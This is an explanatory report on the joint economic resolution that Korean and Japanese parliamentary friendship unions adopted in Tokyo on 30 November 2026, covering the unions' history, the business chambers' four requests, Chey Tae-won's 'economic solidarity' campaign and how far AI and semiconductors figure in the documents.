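# The Korean and Japanese lawmakers' resolution on economic cooperation of November 2026

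## What happened in Tokyo on 30 November 2026, and who are the lawmakers involved?

On 30 November 2026, South Korean and Japanese lawmakers met in Tokyo and adopted a special resolution on strengthening economic cooperation between their countries. They belong to the Korea-Japan Parliamentarians' Union and its Japanese counterpart, the Japan-Korea Parliamentarians' Union, whose members are sitting legislators from both governing and opposition parties. The groups held this 46th joint general meeting in an office building of the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's parliament. According to Ahn (2026), in *South Korean, Japanese lawmakers adopt first joint economic resolution*, the resolution is the first of its kind since the groups formed in 1972.

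Neither country's parliament voted on it. The unions are friendship groups, and the resolution expresses the view of their members.

The unions adopted two documents that day: a special resolution on the economy and a joint statement, as at earlier meetings, on history, security and other matters. Two business groups, the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry (KCCI) and its Japanese counterpart (JCCI), also gave the two union chairmen a joint proposal containing four requests. On 3 November, Chey Tae-won, who chairs both the KCCI and the conglomerate SK Group, had asked the chairmen for cross-party support.

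Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea, Japan lawmakers pledge support for closer economic ties, ease immigration procedures*, describes the resolution much as Ahn does, as the unions' first calling for closer economic ties. Park Ji-eun (2026), in *최태원 '한일 경제연대' 제안에 양국 의회 화답…54년 만에 첫 특별결의문*, makes a narrower claim, that the unions adopted a special resolution in response to a proposal from business for the first time in 54 years. The narrower claim is safer because the unions had called for economic cooperation before. At their previous meeting, in Seoul in November 2025, they agreed to raise cooperation to a new height in every area, including the economy, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan, S. Korea Lawmakers Agree to Boost Cooperation* (2025).

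### From normalisation to the present thaw

Korea was a Japanese colony from 1910 to 1945, and Japan and South Korea established diplomatic relations only in 1965. Disputes over the colonial period have recurred since, many of them about Koreans whom Japan put to work in its mines and factories during the Second World War. In 1998 Prime Minister Keizo Obuchi and President Kim Dae-jung issued a joint declaration that paired a Japanese apology for colonial rule with a promise of future-oriented relations, and politicians who want better ties still cite it. Relations reached a low in 2019, after South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime labourers. Japan then tightened controls on exports to South Korea, and a pact on sharing military intelligence nearly collapsed. Relations began to recover around 2022. In August 2025 President Lee Jae Myung and Shigeru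 Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, issued the first joint statement between the two countries' leaders in 17 years, according to Son (2025), in *South Korean President Lee, Japan PM Ishiba vow future-oriented ties*. Lee and Sanae Takaichi, Ishiba's successor, have since visited each other's home towns, Nara in January 2026 and Andong in May. The Andong meeting was their fourth in seven months, by Lee's count in the *Joint Press Statement by President Lee Jae Myung* (2026). They met again in Manila on 17 November, less than two weeks before the lawmakers gathered in Tokyo, and Lee accepted an invitation to Japan for January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea and Japan Agree to Deepen Energy and Supply-Chain Ties* (2026).

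### What the unions are

Contacts between Korean and Japanese lawmakers are almost as old as the two countries' diplomatic relations. On 6 June 1968, nine Japanese and 22 Korean parliamentarians met in Seoul to discuss trade, the treatment of Koreans living in Japan, and security. A friendship association followed in 1972. It became a parliamentarians' league in 1975 and was later renamed a union, according to The National Interest's *Korean and Japanese Legislators Working Together* (2014). There are two separate, almost identically structured bodies, each with its own chairman, secretary-general and members.

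In Japan such a group is one of hundreds of parliamentary leagues, on subjects from bonsai to outer space. The political scientists Koo, Park and Tanaka (2025) define these leagues as voluntary associations that members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, set up outside the parties, factions and committees. A league is not a public body, and a single lawmaker can found one without registering it anywhere. Members pay a monthly fee, usually deducted from their parliamentary salary. Many leagues do nothing. According to a 2005 newspaper column, 70 to 80 percent existed in name only.

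The Japan-Korea union is one of the active parliamentary leagues. Koo collected the 8,236 articles mentioning such leagues that the daily *Asahi Shimbun* published between 1990 and 2023, and has so far coded those from the 1990s by hand. In nearly every year of that decade, the Japan-Korea union was among the five leagues with the most coverage. Press coverage is a rough measure of activity and a worse one of influence, but it at least distinguishes this union from the leagues that never meet.

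The Korean union is independent and receives a government subsidy. The National Interest cited reports from around 2013 that a comparable Korea-China group, housed in the secretariat of the National Assembly (South Korea's parliament), received about a sixth as much.

None of this lets either union pass laws or budgets, which only the Diet and the National Assembly can do. The two parliaments also have an official forum, the Future Dialogue between the Parliaments of South Korea and Japan, which last met in 2018, although the unions have remained active since then. Six days before the unions' meeting, the Assembly's speaker, Cho Jeong-sik, asked Takaichi in Tokyo to support the forum's revival, as IANS reported in *South Korea's National Assembly Speaker discusses bilateral ties with Japanese PM* (2026). The next day, the speaker of the House of Representatives backed the idea and called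 the forum the core of exchange between the two parliaments, according to the House of Representatives (2026).

Official visitors hold separate meetings with the Korean union. In September 2026 five members of the House of Councillors, the Diet's upper house, travelled to Seoul at the invitation of the Assembly's deputy speaker. They held talks with the deputy speaker, then met the Korean union, whose chairman hosted a lunch for them. The House of Councillors' *外国議会との交流（副議長班）* (2026) also lists a discussion with people from Samsung Electronics, SK Group and a Korean business federation that touched on the direction of cooperation on AI and semiconductor markets.

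The unions do have access to policymakers. Lee received the Japanese chairman at the presidential office on 26 June 2026 and said he hoped the two countries would become "close and close again", according to *李대통령, 일한의원연맹 회장 접견…"한일, '가깝고 또 가까운' 사이 되길* (Kim, 2026). Members also move into government. Yun Ho-jung, the Korean union's secretary-general in 2022, was South Korea's interior minister by the time the upper-house delegation visited. An interview by Koo and Tanaka suggests that officers of Japan's cross-party leagues also take their discussions back to their own parties and press the policy bodies there to take them up.

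The joint general meeting is meant to take place every year, and in recent years it has alternated between Tokyo and Seoul. But the pandemic stopped the meetings of 2020 and 2021, as Jiji Press noted in *対北朝鮮、安保対話を推進 3年ぶり総会で共同声明* (2022), and the organisers cancelled the one planned for December 2024 after Yoon Suk-yeol, then South Korea's president, declared martial law. Such gaps help explain why only 46 meetings had been held in 54 years.

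Quarrels between the governments also affect the meetings. At the Tokyo meeting of November 2019, the unions called for an early summit but could not agree on any solution of their own to the wartime labour dispute. The Japanese side's secretary-general admitted this to reporters afterwards, according to Jiji Press' *日韓、早期に首脳会談を=両国議連が声明、打開策示せず* (2019). Conditions were far easier when the unions met in 2026.

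### The two chairmen

Joo Ho-young, who chairs the Korean union, belongs to the People Power Party, the main opposition party. The union's secretary-general, Min Hong-chul, belongs to Lee's governing Democratic Party. Each party held the same post in 2022, when the People Power Party was in government and the Democratic Party was in opposition. A text that both Joo and Min support has backing in both parties, which matters because South Korea's policy towards Japan has often changed with the government.

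Ryota Takeda, the Japanese chairman, is a former internal affairs minister from the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which is also Takaichi's party. In September 2022, when he was secretary-general of the Japanese union, he told a gathering of both groups on the Korean island of Jeju that they had a duty to make the friendship deeper than it was at the time of the 1998 declaration, as Jiji Press reported in *日韓議員が関係改善模索 98年共同宣言に回帰を* (2022). The current secretary-general, Akihisa Nagashima, is an LDP member of the lower house.

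After the LDP lost power to the Democratic Party of Japan in 2009, it resisted giving up the right to name the head of Japan's union. The National Interest mentions reports from 2010 that the dispute had paralysed the union.

### The course of the meeting

About 90 Japanese and 30 Korean lawmakers took part, according to *長生炭鉱 協力継続へ/日韓・韓日議連 合同総会/小池氏らが参加* (2026), an article in *Shimbun Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's daily newspaper. The imbalance is not very surprising, since the Japanese members had offices in or near the building and the Koreans had to fly in. The Korean group was still about a tenth of the 300-seat National Assembly.

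Eight of the Japanese participants were Communists, including Akira Koike, a vice-chairman of the union. "Cross-party" here covers a wide range of views, since Koike and Takeda would agree on very little in the Diet.

Both secretaries-general gave keynote speeches, which Akahata summarises briefly. Nagashima acknowledged that the two countries disagree on some issues and argued that this made it all the more important to talk and to approach the difficult questions honestly. Min argued that a future-oriented relationship requires both sides to face the past squarely and respect each other's positions, and presented the 1998 declaration as a vision of the future.

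In the subcommittee on society and culture, Koike asked for continued cooperation in recovering human remains from the Chosei undersea coal mine in western Japan. A flood there killed 183 people in 1942, 136 of them from the Korean peninsula. Koike also called for a law to help Koreans whom the Allies convicted of war crimes as Japanese subjects and whom Japan later excluded from state support because of their nationality.

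A different subcommittee, for the economy, science and technology, handles the business requests. Lee Gyu-lee reports that Joo promised the subcommittee would keep reviewing them and the unions would try to turn them into tangible results. Joo's emphasis differed slightly from that of the keynotes. Joo said the two countries should handle their hardest disputes calmly and pursue economic cooperation "boldly and swiftly".

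The press accounts each omit one of the two documents the unions adopted. Akahata leads with the coal mine and does not mention the special resolution, while Park Ji-eun, working largely from KCCI material, does not mention the joint statement.

### Economic security and semiconductors

Korean and Japanese officials often discuss economic security, which means protecting a country's supplies, key technologies and infrastructure from disruption or from pressure by other states. For example, a government might stockpile oil, look for a second supplier of a rare metal, or stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a sensitive technology. Ordinary trade policy mostly aims for cheaper goods and larger markets, whereas economic security may justify paying more for a supplier who is less likely to cut a country off.

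The two governments already hold a regular dialogue on economic security, separately from the unions. South Korea's presidential office and Japan's National Security Secretariat held the fifth round in Tokyo on 1 September 2026. The Korea Times' *Korea, Japan hold economic security dialogue to discuss nurturing advanced tech* (2026) connects economic security with AI, semiconductors, critical minerals, energy supplies and the protection of advanced technology. The term is so broad that a pledge to cooperate on it can mean anything from sharing oil stocks to guarding chip designs.

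Strictly, a semiconductor is a material, such as silicon, whose conductivity engineers can control, but the word usually refers to the chips made from it. A chip can hold many billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Logic chips use them to calculate, and memory chips use them to store data. An AI system needs large numbers of both, because a processor can't do useful work until data reaches it. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps and requires very pure chemicals, polished silicon discs called wafers, and machines that only a few companies can build. A shortage of just one of these inputs, even a cheap one, can stop a factory, which is why semiconductors come up in almost every discussion of economic security.

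## What does the resolution say, and where does AI come in?

The resolution's title, translated from the Korean that Park gives, is "Special Resolution on Strengthening Korea-Japan Economic Cooperation". The title contains neither "economic security" nor "economic solidarity", Chey's name for his plan to link the two economies more closely. Reporters paraphrased the resolution without quoting it at length, in articles that also covered the chambers' joint proposal, so readers can easily credit the lawmakers with requests that only the chambers made.

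In Lee's article, for example, simpler immigration procedures are a request from the chambers, although the headline alone suggests that the lawmakers pledged them. Edaily's *"한일 전용 입국심사대 상설화"…한일경제계, 양국의회에 건의* (2026) reported the same request on the evening before the meeting, when the unions had not yet adopted anything. The chambers' other requests concern digital payments, hiring and startups. All four requests are fairly specific. Judging by the press accounts, the resolution is much less so.

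### What the lawmakers pledged

Lee, Ahn and Park all report that the unions promised to support more exchange between the two countries, better conditions for companies and cooperation in emerging industries. They differ slightly on the details, perhaps because they were all condensing the same material. Park cites the KCCI as a source, and the KCCI supplied the photographs in Lee's and Ahn's articles. If all three relied on its account of the resolution, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

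Ahn writes of travel and economic exchanges, Park of exchanges of people and economic exchanges, and Lee simply of bilateral exchanges. People already make about 15 million visits a year between the two countries, so the lawmakers want to increase an already large flow. Ahn also mentions parliamentary diplomacy as a method, meaning lawmakers' own dealings with foreign legislators and officials, as distinct from negotiations between foreign ministries. The unions can do this without anyone's permission, but they can't open an immigration lane.

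The pledge on business conditions is less clear. Ahn writes that the lawmakers want to make it easier for companies to do business in each other's markets. Lee and Park describe it more loosely, as improving the business environment, which could include domestic rules unrelated to the neighbouring country. Ahn's reading fits a resolution on cooperation better. None of the three reporters' lists of pledges includes a specific regulation, tax or permit that the lawmakers want to change.

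Lee lists talent exchanges as a separate pledge, while Ahn and Park do not. The difference may come from translation. Park's Korean phrase for exchanges of people could cover tourists, students and engineers, and an English-language reporter could reasonably have split it into two pledges. But the chambers did ask for talent exchanges and more cross-border hiring, and the unions may have addressed that request in a separate line.

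According to Lee, the unions also urged the two governments and "relevant institutions" to build practical cooperation steadily, on the basis of mutual trust and understanding. Ahn reports that they also asked both governments to take business into account. Officials would probably not refuse such a request, but it would be hard to tell whether they had complied with it.

Finally, the lawmakers promised to keep talking with the business communities of their own countries. This promise is modest, but outsiders can check it more easily than the rest, since they can see whether the meetings take place.

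It is less clear how far the unions committed themselves to the chambers' requests. Ahn writes that they endorsed the joint proposal by adopting the resolution, and Park writes that they accepted the tasks business had proposed. Yet Joo spoke of continuing to review the proposals. Kim Jeong-il, the KCCI's executive vice chairman, expected the resolution to speed up discussion of economic solidarity. He said the KCCI would discuss the requests with the National Assembly and the government and try to turn them into concrete results. Both men's remarks suggest that the requests were not yet settled, so the unions most likely backed the chambers' effort in general and left the individual requests open.

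### What is in the joint statement

The joint statement belongs to an older series. The fullest report of the 2026 one comes from Akahata, which quotes two passages.

One concerns the Chosei mine. The unions refer to an agreement that Lee Jae Myung and Takaichi reached in January 2026, and say that Japan and South Korea will continue to cooperate on recovering and identifying victims' remains. The work is to respect the dignity of the dead and their families and to take safety and expert knowledge into account. Safety matters because anyone searching for remains has to enter a flooded mine under the sea. Koike told the subcommittee that searchers have so far found the remains of only two people.

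The unions' wording on the Chosei mine has become more practical since the previous year. Japan Press Weekly's *Cross-party Japanese and S. Korean parliamentarians in their meeting adopt joint statement* (2025) reports that in November 2025 they called for a dialogue on the Chosei mine and the Sado gold mine, another site of wartime Korean labour, to reach a settlement that would restore the victims' honour and dignity. A year later they referred to the identification of remains.

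In the other passage, the unions confirm that close coordination between Japan and South Korea is important for the complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula and a lasting peace there. Akahata credits this wording to a proposal by Sohei Nihi, a Communist member of the upper house. Nihi may well have proposed it, but the unions had already called for the governments to work closely towards complete denuclearisation in 2025, as Japan Press Weekly and Jiji Press reported. Still, if Akahata is right, a member of a small opposition party got a sentence into a document that the LDP and both of South Korea's main parties accepted.

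Neither passage concerns trade or technology. By putting the economy in a separate document, the unions also gave business groups a text they could welcome without taking a position on wartime labour or North Korea.

### AI, semiconductors and economic security

Lee, Ahn and Park do not mention AI when they describe the special resolution. The closest term is "emerging industries", which Lee and Ahn both use, while Park writes 신산업, "new industries". None of them says which industries the lawmakers meant. Park's list of pledges may be incomplete, because it ends with a Korean word that means roughly "and so on". Park's article mentions AI only in the caption to a photograph of Chey speaking at the University of Tokyo on 21 November about education for an "AI-native society".

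So describing the resolution as a call for cooperation on economic security, AI and semiconductors goes further than these accounts do. The description could still be accurate, because the lawmakers may have listed particular industries that the reporters, or the KCCI's press office, then summarized in a single phrase. The wording could also be in the joint statement, since the unions have dealt with economic relations in earlier joint statements and Akahata quotes only the parts that concern its readers most.

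Business groups and the two governments have been more explicit in other documents. On 31 August 2026 the KCCI and JCCI adopted a joint statement at a meeting in Sendai, Japan, which Kwon (2026) describes in *최태원 "한일 강점 연결해 더 큰 시장"…韓·日, 미래산업 협력*. In October two big-business federations, the Federation of Korean Industries and Japan's Keidanren, reached an agreement that also supported South Korean membership of the CPTPP, a trade pact to which Japan already belongs. Edaily's *한일 경제계, CPTPP 가입 지지…AI·반도체·에너지 협력 확대* (2026) covers that meeting. The governments' wording dates from August 2025, when Lee Jae Myung and Ishiba issued the *日韓首脳会談の結果に関する共同プレスリリース* (2025), a joint press release on their summit in Tokyo.

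| Document | Issued by | Reported wording on technology and security |
|---|---|---|
| Special resolution, 30 November 2026 | The two unions | "Emerging industries" (Lee, Ahn) or "new industries" (Park) |
| Joint statement, 30 November 2026 | The two unions | Denuclearisation and peace on the Korean peninsula (Akahata) |
| Joint proposal, 30 November 2026 | KCCI and JCCI | Digital payments; joint testing of technology by startups and local companies (Park) |
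| Sendai statement, 31 August 2026 | KCCI and JCCI | AI, semiconductors and clean energy; supply chains and energy security (Kwon) |
| Business leaders' agreement, October 2026 | Federation of Korean Industries and Keidanren | AI, semiconductors, energy and resources (Edaily) |
| Summit press release, 23 August 2025 | Lee Jae Myung and Ishiba | Hydrogen and AI; economic security |

The lawmakers probably did not mean to leave AI out. The chambers that lobbied them had listed it among the "future industries" three months earlier, and the two leaders had done much the same in 2025, in a section of their press release headed with that phrase. Some lawmakers had also discussed AI with Samsung and SK during a September visit to Seoul, which the House of Councillors recorded. Although "new industries" and "future industries" differ slightly, an educated Korean or Japanese reader in late 2026 would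 expect either phrase to include AI.

The case for semiconductors is nearly as good, though the label "future industry" fits them awkwardly. Both countries have made chips for decades, and little about the industry is new except the demand AI has created. At Sendai, the chambers still counted it as a future industry. The leaders gave hydrogen and AI as their examples.

Economic security is a policy goal rather than an industry, and a government can pursue it in AI, oil or the supply of fertiliser. In the 2025 press release, Lee and Ishiba mentioned it together with national security, in a passage about closer communication between leaders and between officials at other levels, and dealt with future industries separately. A promise to support emerging industries does not clearly include, say, a promise to warn the other country before restricting exports. The chambers came closer to economic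 security at Sendai, where they backed the governments' cooperation on critical minerals and wanted the two countries to hold larger stockpiles and share oil and gas. But they treated these as matters of supply chains and energy security, separate from AI and chips.

The chambers also didn't ask the lawmakers for anything specifically on AI. None of the headings in their joint proposal mentions AI or semiconductors, although the two organisations had promised in August to expand cooperation on both. The closest request is about startups. The chambers want support to go beyond helping a startup enter the other country's market, so that it can test its technology with a company there and sell the result locally. AI startups could use this help, but so could companies that make medical devices or farm robots.

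AI appears in the business groups' broad statements of intent but not in the list of things they wanted lawmakers to act on. One possible reason is that lawmakers have less influence over it. They can press ministries about immigration counters and payment rules, but memory-chip contracts and joint research on AI depend much more on companies, and on governments with money to spend. Chambers of commerce also represent many small firms and regional businesses, for which an easier trip to Osaka or Busan may matter more than a semiconductor strategy. Neither explanation comes from the chambers themselves.

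### Is it really a first?

Headline writers made broader claims than reporters about the resolution's place in history. The headline on Park's article calls it the first special resolution in 54 years, whereas Park limits the claim to resolutions that business had requested. Song (2026), in *주호영 의원, 한일의원연맹 54년 만에 첫 경제협력 특별결의 이끌어*, limits it in nearly the same words, under a headline about the first special resolution on economic cooperation. Song credits Joo with leading the resolution's adoption, while Park traces the resolution to Chey's proposal.

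Someone would have to search the records of the previous 45 general meetings to show that the unions had never adopted a special resolution of any kind, or even that they had never adopted one on the economy. The reports cite no such search. Press coverage of the most recent meetings is consistent with the claim about the economy, since it describes joint statements and no separate economic resolution.

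The unions' 2024 meeting was cancelled, so they met only twice in the three years before the resolution, in Tokyo in September 2023 and in Seoul in November 2025. They therefore issued only two joint statements in that time.

In the 2023 statement, which marked the 25th anniversary of the 1998 declaration, the lawmakers called on the two governments to pursue common interests for mutual benefit and to keep up sincere talks on unresolved disputes, according to Japan Press Weekly (2023). They also reaffirmed that they would work to restore the honour and dignity of the people affected by those disputes, and to eradicate hate speech and hate crime. "Common interests" presumably includes trade and investment, but the weekly reports no passage specifically about the economy and none about technology.

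The economy appears in the 2025 statement only in a list with politics, society and culture. The unions then addressed the wartime mines, North Korea's weapons, its abductions of Japanese and South Korean citizens, and hate speech. They noted that Japan's law against hate speech would be ten years old in 2026. Neither Japan Press Weekly nor Jiji Press mentions AI or semiconductors in its summary.

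A summary that doesn't mention chips or AI is only weak evidence that the resolution doesn't either, particularly when the publication has a strong interest in wartime history and discrimination. But Jiji Press, a general news agency with no such leaning, also used its limited space for North Korea and the Sado mine. If the unions had adopted a substantial passage on chips or AI, an editor in Tokyo would probably have found room for it. Both outlets could easily have left out a passing reference.

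The meeting before that, in 2022, was similar. The lawmakers condemned North Korean missile launches and agreed that the two countries needed to normalise their relations, as Gong reported in *Korea-Japan Lawmakers "Strongly Condemn North Korea's Missile Provocations"*. Relations had only begun to recover, and the unions had more pressing matters to discuss than business cooperation.

The 2026 resolution is therefore new in a limited way. The lawmakers had already said they wanted closer economic ties but, judging by the coverage, had not given the economy a separate text with its own pledges at these recent meetings.

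The narrower claim, that the unions had never before adopted a special resolution at the request of business, is probably right but less impressive than it sounds. The KCCI says it had never before joined a foreign chamber of commerce in submitting proposals to lawmakers, so the unions had never received a joint request from these two chambers. Other business groups may have approached the unions over the years.

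## What did business leaders ask for, and why did they turn to lawmakers?

The joint proposal grew out of a campaign that Chey has run since 2023 under the name "economic solidarity". In August 2026 Chey explained the term as building a larger market and industrial ecosystem together, beyond increasing trade, according to Seo and Lim (2026), in *최태원 "韓日 합치면 6조달러 시장…더 큰 산업생태계 만들자"*. The term is broad enough that some supporters would be content with common technical standards, while others want a treaty founding an economic community.

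### Chey's case for economic solidarity

Chey told the chambers' meeting in Sendai that a good product used to sell anywhere, but that a company's competitiveness now also depends on the size of its market and the security of its supplies and energy. The world economy is splitting into blocs, and the Korean and Japanese home markets are shrinking. Chey also thinks the two countries' industries complement each other more than they compete, so each country could widen the other's market. The two countries have a combined GDP of more than 6 trillion dollars.

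That figure is the correct sum of the two countries' GDPs, and Japan accounts for roughly two thirds of it. But a company in Busan that wants to sell in Osaka still has to deal with a different currency, language and set of product rules.

On 3 November Chey went further and told a forum in Seoul that cooperation could bring more than 1 trillion dollars in "synergy", through growth and lower costs. Chey wants the countries to work together on AI and semiconductors, and to save money on energy and on welfare and health care for their ageing populations. Jeon (2026), in *최태원, 한일 '1조달러 시너지' 제안..."이제 함께 건널 때"*, reports no period or method of calculation for the figure, so it means little. If Chey meant a trillion dollars every year, cooperation would have to enlarge two mature economies by about a sixth. A trillion over 20 years is much more plausible, since it would be 50 billion dollars a year,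 less than 1 percent of their combined GDP.

Chey has a business interest in the cooperation he advocates. SK Group controls SK hynix, a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside AI processors and feed them data quickly. SK hynix buys materials and equipment from Japan, and other SK companies refine oil and run a telephone network, so cooperation on chips, energy and AI would help several of them. Chey also chairs two of the organisations that promote the idea, the KCCI and the Chey Institute for Advanced Studies, a research foundation. His interests don't make the argument wrong, but the trillion-dollar figure deserves the same caution as a company's forecast of its own sales.

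### From Sendai to Tokyo

The leaders of the two chambers first met in 1985, and their meeting in Sendai was the 15th. Sixteen business people came from South Korea and 12 from Japan. The theme was regional cooperation, and the Korean party included the heads of several city chambers as well as people from SK, Hyundai Motor and Korean Air, as Kwon reports. Easier travel benefits an airline, but the city chambers had other priorities. The head of Daegu's chamber asked for friendly visits to lead to real business, with companies matched to buyers in the other country.

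Neither Kwon nor Seo and Lim report a project, budget or deadline for AI, semiconductors and clean energy, the three fields named in the joint statement. The only date given for future industries is 2027, when the chambers want to use a horticultural exhibition in Yokohama to promote environmental innovation.

Participants made more specific suggestions in the discussions, including joint research in advanced industries and work on green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity. Chey mentioned a trial of passport-free travel, more investment between the two countries' startups and data sharing for AI. The head of the Jeonju chamber suggested letting travellers between Gimpo and Haneda, the city airports of Seoul and Tokyo, enter with a mobile identity card.

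Chey and Ken Kobayashi, the JCCI's chairman, agreed the same month to take a joint proposal to lawmakers. By the time it reached Tokyo, the proposal was more modest than the earlier ideas. The chambers asked for dedicated immigration lanes, whereas Chey had talked of travel without passports. Reporters' summaries of the proposal also do not mention data for AI, which had been one of the earlier ideas.

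Chey appealed to Joo and Takeda on 3 November and explained why in the speech at the forum that day. Chey said economic cooperation needed something to keep it going through political ups and downs, and that cross-party support from both parliaments could make governments and companies feel safe enough to try bolder things.

Business leaders already had access to governments. South Korea's trade minister had addressed a meeting of Korean and Japanese executives less than two weeks earlier, and the president had received the Japanese visitors the same day. But ministers change, and a Korean president serves a single five-year term. A company that trains staff or builds a plant for the neighbouring market needs conditions to hold for longer than that. Backing from both of South Korea's main parties offers some assurance that the next government won't drop the whole idea, which is a good reason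 to approach the lawmakers' unions in particular.

It is unclear how much assurance lawmakers can give, since they face the same voters as presidents do. Yukiko Fukagawa, an economist at Waseda University, warns in *日韓における新たな経済通商協力の可能性と課題* (2026), a report for Keidanren's research institute, that politicians in both countries still have an incentive to exploit national feeling. Fukagawa expects the present enthusiasm to fade along with the shared sense of crisis unless concrete projects follow. Takeda seems to have understood what business wanted. In an earlier version of Lee Gyu-lee's article, *Korea, Japan business leaders urge lawmakers to ease immigration procedures* (2026), Takeda promises to do the utmost to keep future economic cooperation from being "swayed by political circumstances".

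Besides appealing to lawmakers, Chey used the forum to announce a website where companies and officials could see existing joint projects and avoid duplicating them. On 12 November the Chey Institute co-hosted a conference on a roadmap for economic solidarity, which Kwon describes in *최태원, 한일경제연대 '3·5·10년' 구상 제시…'빅텐트' 추진* (2026). In a video address, Chey asked for three-, five- and ten-year targets and described plans for a permanent "Big Tent" of companies, academics and research institutes. Six days later the institute and the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* launched a private platform to identify joint tasks in economic security and future industries. Edaily treats the platform as the first step towards Chey's economic community.

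The roadmap is far more ambitious than anything the chambers asked of the lawmakers. On 30 November, senior executives of the two chambers handed the union chairmen a document about airports, payment apps, jobs and startups. The roadmap, proposed by Sohn Yul, a professor at Yonsei University, has three stages. Until 2031 the two countries would cooperate issue by issue, with South Korea's entry into the CPTPP as an early task. They would declare a comprehensive economic partnership between 2032 and 2036, and sign an agreement on an economic community between 2037 and 2045.

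### The four requests

The chambers made four requests, none of them specifically about AI. The first is for permanent airport immigration lanes reserved for Korean and Japanese travellers. The two countries tried such lanes for a month in June 2025, and the KCCI says the feedback was positive. Lee Gyu-lee and Park give no waiting times or passenger numbers from the trial, so it is hard to judge how much time the lanes saved.

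The chambers also ask the governments to consider preclearance, though only to study it. A traveller from Seoul to Tokyo would pass Japanese immigration in Seoul, before boarding, and could then leave the airport in Tokyo much as a domestic passenger does. The United States runs a similar system at airports in Canada and Ireland. Preclearance is a much larger step than opening a lane, because one country's officials would have to carry out border checks inside the other.

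Both measures would mainly help tourists and people on short business trips. According to Fukagawa, companies at a workshop in April 2026 complained instead that visas and residence permits took too much time and paperwork in both countries. Press accounts of the joint proposal don't mention work visas, even though the proposal includes a request for more hiring across the border.

Koreans would probably benefit more, since far more of them visit Japan than Japanese visit South Korea. About 60 percent of South Koreans hold a passport, compared with fewer than 20 percent of Japanese. The weak yen and worries about language also keep Japanese people at home, and a new airport lane would not change either of these.

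The second request is for wider acceptance of QR-code and mobile payments, in shops and on public transport. Park says Korean and Japanese travellers should be able to pay in each other's country with the app they use at home. Some Japanese shops already accept some Korean apps. Transport is harder, because most Japanese ticket gates read contactless cards and can't scan a code on a phone screen. Payment companies and railway operators would have to do much of the work, and they will want to know who pays for the new equipment.

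Third, the chambers want more internships for Korean students at Japanese companies, recruitment fairs for Japanese employers, and events that match applicants with jobs in particular regions. To support these requests, they cite 2.2 job openings per job seeker in Japan and 0.36 in South Korea.

Lee Gyu-lee quotes these two ratios without defining them. Such a ratio is normally the number of vacancies that employers register with public employment offices divided by the number of people looking for work through those offices. Japan's labour ministry publishes two versions. The better-known one includes vacancies and applications carried over from earlier months and has been around 1.2 in recent years. The other counts only new vacancies and new applicants and has been a little above 2, so the chambers probably used that one. South Korea's labour ministry also compares new vacancies with new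 applicants, which would make the comparison reasonably fair.

If these are the right series, both ratios cover job seekers of all ages, not just young people, and leave out posts that employers advertise elsewhere, as large Korean companies usually do. Dividing one ratio by the other therefore doesn't show that a Korean graduate is six times as likely to find work in Japan. Many of Japan's vacancies are also in fields such as care, construction and transport, and students looking for an internship may not want them.

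The broader point holds, since Japan is short of workers and South Korea has more applicants than registered vacancies. Speakers at the April workshop also said that Japan lacks people with AI and digital skills, so some of the young Koreans could end up in AI jobs. Losing workers who settle in Japan would be a problem for South Korea in the long run, because its fertility rate recovered to only 0.80 children per woman in 2025 and its labour force is set to shrink quickly. The chambers call the request an exchange of talent, but the measures that reporters list mostly involve Koreans going to work in Japan.

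The request for joint trials between startups and local companies also addresses a lopsided flow. Many Korean startups want to enter Japan, while Japanese companies seldom go to South Korea. People at the workshop attributed this partly to caution and poor knowledge of the Korean market, where a startup usually needs a relationship with one of the big conglomerates. Companies in both countries also struggled to find suitable partners. A startup needs a local partner before it can run a joint trial, so introductions may matter as much as the trials. Korean and Japanese executives want to make these introductions by inviting regional companies to a startup forum that organisers hope to revive in 2027, and are already discussing the idea.

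### The big-business meeting of 23 October

That plan came up at a separate meeting in Seoul on 23 October 2026, where the Federation of Korean Industries and Keidanren backed South Korean entry into the CPTPP. The two federations have met since 1983, and this was their 33rd conference.

The fullest account is Kim Hyun-il's *한일 경제계 "신시장·신산업으로 새로운 60년 개척"* (2026). Kim Jung-kwan, South Korea's trade minister, asked the two countries to take a common position as trade rules change, and suggested cooperation on physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). The Korean federation's chairman, Ryu Jin, called for a joint response to American trade policy and joint work on technical standards and data rules. In a later session, participants agreed that their countries should help write international rules for AI and moving data across borders.

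The AI agenda was therefore mostly about rules. Kim Hyun-il describes no chip project, although Edaily reports that the federations agreed to do more on semiconductors. Cooperation on energy was further along. Korea Gas Corporation and the Japanese energy company JERA already work together on liquefied natural gas, and participants discussed swapping more cargoes in emergencies and extending the arrangement to cover trade with other countries.

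Yoshinobu Tsutsui, Keidanren's chairman, then visited Lee Jae Myung with a delegation that included the chairman of Sumitomo Chemical and the executive chair of Hitachi. Lee told them that cooperation between the two countries was essential in supply chains for advanced industries, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee calls for closer S. Korea-Japan supply chain cooperation* (2026). He also said that people in each country had come to feel more positively about the other, and that he hoped exchanges between ordinary people would grow along with business ties.

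Little of this was new. A year earlier in Tokyo, the two federations had already backed CPTPP entry and work on AI, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Chairman Ryu Jin of FKI* (2025). In January 2026, a committee of the Korea International Trade Association and a Japanese business group issued a joint statement on industrial cooperation in the age of AI, according to Financial News' *Korean and Japanese Business Communities Issue Joint Statement* (2026). Business groups repeat their requests partly because persistence sometimes works, though it had not yet worked on the CPTPP.

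### The CPTPP question

The CPTPP removes most tariffs between its 12 members, which include Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and sets common rules on matters such as data. Its members produce about 15 percent of the world's GDP. Tsutsui said at the Seoul meeting that Keidanren was looking forward to South Korea applying to join.

The Korean government, meanwhile, was delaying its application to join the CPTPP. On 28 September it published an assessment of how membership would affect the economy, which added to the worries of farmers' groups that were already protesting. The Korea Times reported in *Lee orders renewed discussions on possible membership to CPTPP* (2026) that on 6 October President Lee Jae Myung told the cabinet to restart discussions with farmers and fishers from scratch, without rushing to a fixed conclusion. Lee also told officials to hold back the application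 until after the end of the year. Yet on 22 October Kim Jung-kwan assured a parliamentary audit that South Korea would join. Kim said this broadly matched the president's position, because more consultation could win farmers and fishers over.

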